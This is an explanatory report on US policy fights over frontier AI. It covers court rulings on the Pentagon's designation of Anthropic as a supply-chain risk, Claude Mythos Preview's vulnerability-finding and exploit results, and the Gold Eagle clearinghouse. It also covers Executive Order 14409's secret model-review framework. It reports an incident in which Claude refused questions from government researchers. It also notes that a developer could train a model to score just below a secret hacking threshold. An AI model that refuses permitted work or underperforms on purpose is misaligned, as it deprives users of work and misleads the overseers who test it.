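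She found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

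Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, but she made the injunction permanent. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she refused the government even a short delay. National Law Review's later *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case.

### The Washington case

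The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was less receptive from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as reasoning that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas a suspension would have meant judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict", which at that time was with Iran. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court did agree to speed up the case because it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

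On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the court's opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The law does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

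Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the two incidents the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had reportedly objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths, and the court found that fear reasonable.

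Lin had read the same history very differently. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She traced the military complaint to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. These facts matter a great deal in judging whether Anthropic is a saboteur, but much less if any refusal counts as a risk, whatever its cause.

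Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering, so it should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. The National Law Review's analysis of the ban adds that even a software company able to cut off a customer for non-payment might be designated.

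The majority's reading seems to leave few limits. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures could have been a limit, but the court accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of each system that used Claude.

The courts' readings of the two statutes can both stand because the statutes are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit said so, and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252. But the courts disagree about free speech. Lin concluded that the government acted because Anthropic had criticised it publicly. The D.C. Circuit found that the government acted because of the contract dispute, since the Pentagon had tolerated years of the company's advocacy and kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Lin thought the continued talks suggested that officials wanted both a deal and a public punishment.

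On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. As of 20 November, the court had not decided on the petition. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

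Unless that happens and Anthropic wins, the Section 4713 designation remains in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned in November that contractors relying on Claude for federal work still faced legal risk.

### One government, several policies

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, other officials were asking for its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using it around April, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the Pentagon itself was divided. Amodei also met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on the model.

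A model that looks for software flaws may be easier to isolate than one that helps to run a battle, and the government could have used this to justify treating the two uses differently. But it gave Lin no evidence to explain the difference, and she took its interest in Mythos as evidence against its claim that Anthropic was a likely saboteur.

The Commerce Department's CAISI also kept its testing agreement with Anthropic, even though the White House reportedly removed Collin Burns as the centre's director because he had worked at the company. The agreement served a different purpose from the designation, since the government benefited from knowing what Anthropic's models could do whether or not the military bought them.

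Federal officials again disagreed about Anthropic after Lin's August ruling. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the government and Anthropic as "in tune together". The next day Michael posted that the company "is still a designated supply chain risk". The Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" Claude, and the Federal Communications Commission had placed orders for it in May and July.

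### What other developers accepted

Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses on classified systems before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the ban. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" terms, but said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI's published contract language tied these limits to existing rules. For example, its models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept its models in the cloud, with its own safety filters, and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater".

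Google followed in April. Its classified agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information, a technology news site. The agreement described the system as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with a larger group of companies that included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia.

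OpenAI and Google therefore got wording on the two subjects Anthropic cared about, while the Pentagon kept its principle that the law sets the limits. The difference would matter most if Congress or the Pentagon loosened the rules, because a limit that depends on current policy could then weaken, while Anthropic's exceptions would still have applied.

In June 2026 the administration addressed the fear that a supplier could shut off its technology. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) requires vendors to get approval before disabling systems the military depends on. Michael had accused Anthropic of being able to disable Claude, but the company had no access to the model once the Pentagon had installed it. The rule probably matters more for models that developers run in their own cloud, where they can cut off access. It also doesn't settle what a supplier may train a model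 to refuse, which was central to the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

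## Claude Mythos Preview and how governments learn of hacking abilities

On 7 April 2026, during its court fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not release generally because the model was too good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected defenders access to the model so they could start repairing their software before similar models became widely available. No federal law required Anthropic to tell the government what the model could do.

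### What Anthropic measured

An attacker who finds a vulnerability still needs an exploit, a working method of using it to crash a machine or take control of it. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to exploit them unaided. Mythos Preview could do both, and it could combine several vulnerabilities into one complete attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) cite this ability in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

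*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models on two sets of tasks. In the first, the models tried to write exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. In the second, the models had one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded the worst crash each model caused on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program.

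| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | 150–175 at level 1, about 100 at level 2 | 595 in total |
| Crashes at levels 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Complete control (level 5) | 0 | 10 |

Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws used in the first test, so the test measured skill at building attacks, not at finding new weaknesses. The ten level-5 results are more worrying because the model achieved them against fully patched software.

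Mythos Preview did so well on Anthropic's existing tests that they were no longer very informative, and a model can also pass such tests by using known flaws memorized from its training data. Anthropic therefore had it search real software for unreported flaws. The researchers ran it on isolated systems without internet access. A second copy of the model screened its reports, and contractors checked the most serious ones before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

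The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The roughly thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it, though Anthropic did not consider that flaw critical. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

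Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for these tasks, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, governments have to test any strong new general-purpose model for hacking ability, even if its developer did not train it to hack.

### How much outsiders could check

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these claims, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises the company's technology. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic could publish few details. It acknowledged that this made some of its claims difficult to verify.

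Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from its unpublished reports. It promised to release the reports no later than 135 days after telling the affected maintainers about the flaws. Anyone could then recompute the codes and confirm that Anthropic had held those documents in April. The hashes protect well against a company inventing findings afterwards, but they don't show how serious the flaws are.

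Anthropic based its assessment of the flaws' severity on 198 reports that its contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors matched the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. From this, Anthropic projected that it had found over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. The projection assumes that the reviewed reports resemble the rest, which may not be true because the company's procedure was to send contractors the highest-severity findings.

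AISI found in its tests that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than earlier models, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. This gave Anthropic some independent support.

### Who learned of the model, and when

Technology companies were among the first to learn of the model's hacking abilities, and many of Anthropic's partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement. The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

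Anthropic said on 7 April that it was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed the following week that the talks were continuing despite the Pentagon dispute. That same week Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the White House budget office, emailed Cabinet departments under the subject line "Mythos Model Access". The News International's *White House to give US agencies access to Anthropic AI, report says*, citing Bloomberg, reports that his office was setting up protections so that agencies could begin using Mythos, possibly in a modified version. Barbaccia gave no timetable and did not promise every department access. The NSA and NASA were reportedly using the model by then or soon afterwards.

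Large banks were also early users, and their regulators soon took an interest. At his confirmation hearing for Federal Reserve chair, Kevin Warsh told senators that the central bank had to be proactive about the cyber risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent brought together the heads of the AI developers and the country's largest banks. He described those contacts to the Senate Finance Committee on 3 June, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

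Britain could learn about the model's abilities unusually directly for a foreign government because AISI could test it. All 11 outside launch partners are based in the United States, and Anthropic's announcement mentioned talks only with American officials. A foreign bank without access to the model could not use it to search its own software, but would still benefit from repairs to the operating systems and browsers it uses. On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in a statement carried by the NSA that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk". Canada, Australia and New Zealand could have relied on American or British findings, so the warning does not show how much access they had.

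### Agencies without instructions

On 10 June, two months after Barbaccia's email, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that federal agency technology leaders still lacked clear direction on how to get the model and use it on their networks. Defense One, which ran the same article as *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, linked the White House's silence to its failed attempt to ban Anthropic's products. Officials had good reason to hesitate while the court cases over that ban and the Pentagon's designations were unresolved.

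Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), addressed part of the problem. It gave CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, 30 days to issue directives and guidance meant to help federal agencies, states and local authorities get cybersecurity tools, including "where appropriate" the models with the strongest hacking ability. The order also named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which run essential services but are unlikely to be among a developer's launch partners.

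### The price of a head start

Early access helps defenders only until attackers have similar tools, and open-weight models such as Kimi K3 were only a few months behind. Fixing a flaw takes time even when a model finds it in an afternoon, because maintainers have to confirm the problem, write a patch and get users to install it.

Giving more organisations access puts more defenders to work but also creates more opportunities for a leak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each organisation has an independent 1% chance of letting the model or its findings escape. The chance of at least one leak among n organisations is

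1 − 0.99^n

This comes to about 10% for the 11 launch partners, 40% for 51 organisations and over 99% for 500. The real risk depends on how well each organisation protects its systems, but each added organisation raises it.

Project Glasswing limits the damage from any single leak of findings. Partners search mainly their own systems and the open-source code they depend on, and Anthropic reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers. A thief who broke into one partner would probably get a small part of all the findings, unless the thief also gained access to the model.

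The favouritism is harder to remove. Anthropic, a private company with products to sell, chose who was on the list, and a bank on it can repair its software months before a competitor knows that anything is wrong. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body, bringing together companies and public agencies, might eventually be better suited to run the work. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and said Glasswing's members would move into it. Defenders whom Anthropic had not invited can apply to the program, but the company still decides who qualifies.

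### The Treasury's clearinghouse

AI tools can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and several teams may waste time reporting the same one. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to address both problems, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse was supposed to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, confirm the findings and help distribute the most urgent fixes first.

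Companies take part voluntarily. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told Bessent that this would put the banking system and national security at risk. Warner called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent replied that the only change was to the deadline, cut from 90 days to 30, and that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety.

The administration announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The White House (2026) listed the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as the agencies working with industry. It declined to name the companies, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said developers of open-source AI models were included, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

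SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described Anthropic as an expected participant in the initiative. A senior official told reporters that Mythos would be one of the closed models used to search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk four months earlier, called Gold Eagle "the vanguard of America's cyber defense" in the launch announcement.

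Gold Eagle tries to stop participants from scanning the same software twice. It also checks whether each flaw they report is real and whether someone has already reported it. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), reports that meet CISA's disclosure rules then open a case in VINCE, an existing platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs to coordinate the disclosure and repair of flaws. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and work on repairs, but they cannot order a company to fix anything.

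Officials said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and validating reports. They were still building a way to pass the information to affected organisations without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. On 14 August CISA described Gold Eagle as software for receiving, validating and deduplicating AI-assisted reports, a narrower job than the order had given it. CISA said it would supplement private efforts, not replace them.

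Security specialists disagreed about whether the AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse was worth having. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor argued that private companies were already doing the work well. He said the government should restore CISA's staff and partnerships, which the administration had cut, before building something new. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, doubted that organisations still needed much help telling real flaws from false ones, but thought government advice on what to do about the real ones would be useful.

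Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, saw value in a clearinghouse that removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she thought Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre had too few analysts for a programme of this size, and that the Treasury lacked the trust that the centre and CISA had built with researchers. She urged the government to record a baseline now so that it could later show whether Gold Eagle had helped. One measure would be the delay between an exploit and a patch. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches arrived on average seven days after exploits.

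Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be an attractive target. Project Glasswing leaves much of this information with separate companies and maintainers, whereas Gold Eagle collects it in one place, where an intruder could find ways into many unpatched systems. In late November an unauthorised user accessed part of the systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. No public evidence connects that breach with Gold Eagle, but it weakens confidence in the Treasury, which leads the project.

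Companies also have legal reasons not to report flaws. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that firms needed clearer legal protection when they reported flaws voluntarily. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some protection against lawsuits and regulatory enforcement. But *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, warned that the act would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. A senior official had said in July that without renewal the project would be "fundamentally challenged".

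### The December warning about cryptography

The public learned about Mythos Preview from its developer in April. On 2 December 2026, it was the government that announced new findings, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not say which cryptographic systems were affected.

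An earlier sign that AI models could do this kind of work came in July, when Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found new weaknesses in two cryptographic methods, as described in CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*. One was a candidate for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers, and the other was a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Since neither was a standard in everyday use, the December statement probably refers to other discoveries.

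Weaknesses in cryptography are often harder to repair than ordinary software flaws. A maintainer can patch a single program, but a cipher may be built into millions of devices, and replacing it can take years. Someone who has already recorded encrypted messages may also be able to read them later, even after the cipher is replaced. This is a strong reason to warn governments and large technology companies early. It is also a reason to withhold the details from the public, because attackers could exploit them long after publication.

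The agencies' wording could describe a limited threat now or a wider one later. They expected these AI capabilities to reach criminals and hostile states, and called for faster upgrades to digital infrastructure. The administration had already ordered a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in June, in Executive Order 14412. But the December statement set no deadlines or technical requirements, and a bank could not tell from it whether its own systems were at risk. The administration said it was increasing contact with companies in critical sectors, both individually and in groups, so some of them may know more than the public does.

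## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished testing framework

On 21 May 2026, six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and hacking in front of invited technology executives. He called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical text, Executive Order 14409, without a ceremony. The order set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The White House finished the detailed rules in August but decided not to publish them.

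### The draft Trump would not sign

Trump said he disliked parts of the draft and thought it "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). He did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had taken the industry's objections to Trump the night before. According to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, Sacks said that companies were already cooperating and that a federal review could slow them down and help China. He also feared that a voluntary system would one day become compulsory. According to Kahn (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also played a key part in the lobbying. OpenAI reportedly supported the order, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative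 leaders had urged him to sign it. Politico also heard a more mundane explanation, that the top chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

News reports disagreed about what Trump had turned down. Quartz (2026) wrote that the order would have required companies to give the government previews of their models. SiliconANGLE (2026) described participation as voluntary, but said that companies would submit models "at least 90 days" before release. The leaked draft, which Gizmodo printed in full, contradicts both accounts. It let developers offer access for "up to 90 days" and had the same clause against mandatory licensing as the final order.

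The lobbying firm BGR compared the draft with Trump's final version and found two notable differences. The final version cut the access period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also brought in the Commerce Secretary, whereas the draft had told the lead agencies to consult the director of NIST directly. Neither text mentions CAISI, which is part of NIST. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was therefore nearly right when he told the Senate that only the deadline had changed.

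Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won little more than a delay, since the government would still define which models counted and help choose who got them early. But the shorter period mattered to companies that release a new model every few months. It also eased a worry, reported by PPC Land (2026), that a 90-day review might stop developers from sharing models with allied countries for their own safety tests.

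The White House presented the final order as a limited measure to protect critical infrastructure and the government's own networks. In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2026), it said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it considered government overreach.

### What section 3 says

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

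The benchmark measures models' hacking ability. A model that scores above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Pentagon, but none of them has a veto. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that developers may learn little about how the government evaluated their models and will have limited means of challenging the result.

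Under Biden's 2023 order, a developer could calculate in advance whether a model would cross the threshold. The threshold under Executive Order 14409 is based on ability, which a developer can't calculate in advance, and it is secret, so a developer can only find out whether a model crosses it by asking.

The framework is supposed to let developers ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, they could give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They could also work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

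In the Federal Register text, the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which would normally come before public release. Many press reports instead describe them as a period before public release. The order also introduces joint selection of partners by the developer and the government, whereas Anthropic had picked the members of Project Glasswing itself. The text does not specify what happens if the two sides disagree.

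Section 3(c) says that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reads this as an attempt to pre-empt accusations of back-door licensing. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, not any powers they have under other laws, such as export controls. Section 5 adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not sue under the order alone.

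The order also does not specify what should happen if the tests show that a model is dangerous. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported the day before the planned signing that the draft would postpone this question.

### How one model would go through the process

Suppose a developer finishes a model in December 2026 and wants to release it to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 12 April.

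| Date | Step | What the order specifies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks whether the model is covered | No deadline for an answer |
| 25 January | The NSA's director decides that it is | Whom the director must consult, but not the threshold |
| 30 January | Government access begins | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| 1 March | Trusted partners receive the model | The government and the developer choose them together |
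| 12 April | The developer releases the model to the public | Nothing |

On this schedule, government testers first see the model 72 days before the public does. Under the May draft, they could have had it from 1 December, when the developer might still have been finishing it. Some companies wanted 14 days, which would have delayed access until 15 February.

The weakest point is the wait for a decision in January. If the NSA took until 20 February to answer, the developer would have to postpone the partners' release or leave the government nine days for testing. A company whose rival was about to launch would probably be reluctant to wait.

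Suppose that on 20 February the testers discover that the model can take over a power company's network without help. They can tell the developer and ask for a delay. The developer might strengthen the safeguards, shorten the list of partners or release the model as planned, and section 3 gives the government no power to stop the release.

Thirty days is also a short time to make the many long attempts needed for a convincing negative result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps in the system, including a review too short to identify the risks, narrow criteria, and developers that decline to take part.

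### The framework completed in August

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

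The framework may have been less complete than described. On 12 August, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that officials were still working on testing standards and had not yet decided what NIST and CISA would do.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people whom officials briefed. They told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework excludes open models, and under its text, nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they are released. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. They asked companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release versions.

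These reports don't make clear whether the framework covers anything besides hacking. The order's benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", and Campus Technology describes the framework the same way. But the phrase "national security risks" could also cover help with biological weapons.

Asking for a nearly finished model makes the test results more likely to apply to the released version. Tests on an early version can mislead because later training may change what the model can do and how its safeguards behave. But if testers find a serious problem just before launch, the developer has little time to fix it and a strong commercial reason not to try.

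During the 30 days, the model is supposed to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees" would have limited access. Axios did not say whose employees. Nolan takes the word to mean the developer's own staff, which would make the rule unusually demanding. Developers often use new models internally for months before release, and most proposals for regulating AI barely address that period. If the word refers to government employees, the rule is an ordinary precaution against leaks.

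The White House has never fully explained why it won't publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark, but not the framework. The official who announced the framework's completion came closest to giving a reason, telling Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" information to everyone merely because it was unclassified. Semafor asked for the reasons and got no reply. It also reported that officials had told companies at the 4 August meeting about plans for a public event to promote the framework later that month.

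The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). It remained so on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and who had seen it.

### The first reviews

Companies had been showing models to the government before the framework existed. Google, for example, said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

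The clearest example since August is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed before the release that the administration had reviewed the model. He called the process productive and stressed that it was optional, adding, "But we of course did it." Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "Critical" category for hacking ability, the level above "High".

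OpenAI has published its definition of "Critical", but the NSA's definition of a covered frontier model is not public. Altman also did not say in his account how long the review took, which agency ran the tests, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. OpenAI said it would first offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers and then extend access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This resembles the order's trusted-partner stage, but a developer worried about misuse might have done the same without any framework.

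On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly asked both companies not to share the new models with Britain's AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which cites Politico for the request, quotes a senior US official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". ITPro asked both companies to confirm the story, but neither had replied by publication.

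If the official was right, the review includes a rule that is not in the order, which does not mention foreign governments. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The September request does not exclude foreign governments permanently, but it lets them have access only after American testers. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which is compatible with such a policy if American testers had access first.

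The order does not require anyone to publish test results or name the models reviewed, so the public depends on what companies choose to mention and what officials tell reporters. People can learn from these sources that reviews take place, but not whether the reviews find anything.

### One agency for the standard and the verdict

The NSA plays a central role in both setting the threshold and deciding which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Because the benchmark is secret, outside researchers could not easily tell if the threshold was too high, which would let dangerous models through, or too low, which would delay harmless ones.

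Critics also dislike the choice of agency. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a civilian standards body would normally have consulted the public on criteria like these. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence service. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

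There are still good reasons to involve the NSA. Its staff break into foreign networks and defend American ones, so they are unusually well placed to judge whether a model's attack would work against a real target. They also know which weaknesses hostile states are already using. CAISI has to borrow much of this expertise from other agencies. The director's duty to consult other officials provides some check, though all of them work for the same president.

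As a remedy, the Federation proposes keeping the tests secret but bringing in a second set of experts. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the standards independently. These private non-profit or university-run centres work mainly for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work. They have secure buildings and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do in an existing federal programme for approving cloud services.

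This would help with technical errors but do less to make the process independent of the Pentagon. The Pentagon already pays several of these centres, and the NSA is part of it. An assessor with a Pentagon contract might find it awkward to say that the NSA had treated a company unfairly, especially if the Pentagon was fighting that company in court, as it was with Anthropic. A second assessment would also take time, and section 3 allows only 30 days. The assessors could avoid this delay by checking the benchmark in advance instead of reviewing every model.

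### How much has to stay secret

There is a strong case for keeping the benchmark secret. If the threshold were published, hostile states would learn what the United States does and does not measure, and might learn which kinds of attack worry American officials most. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them, or to score just below the threshold, without making it any safer.

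Officials could still publish some of the framework. AISI publishes the number of steps in its simulated attacks and how far each model gets, but not the solutions. The NSA could similarly describe in general terms the abilities that make a model "covered" while keeping the tasks and scores classified.

The benefit of keeping the framework itself secret is less clear. Some of it, such as how officials store unreleased models, could help a thief. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive information about models may attract attackers. But a hostile state would learn little from how developers apply, how soon they can expect an answer, or what officials may do with their models afterwards.

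A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to Trump on 9 September calling for the framework's publication. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House* (2026) puts the number of groups at 28. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that they came from both left and right and told Trump that the government has "a fundamental responsibility" to explain how it reviews models. Americans for Responsible Innovation had earlier compared the framework with bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation and customers need to know that their bank must meet strong standards.

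The comparison with banks is imperfect, because banking rules are compulsory and a company can't violate a voluntary framework in the same sense. But the public has an interest in both cases. When a company says its model went through a government review, its customers can't tell whether that means a month of attacks by skilled testers or a few meetings.

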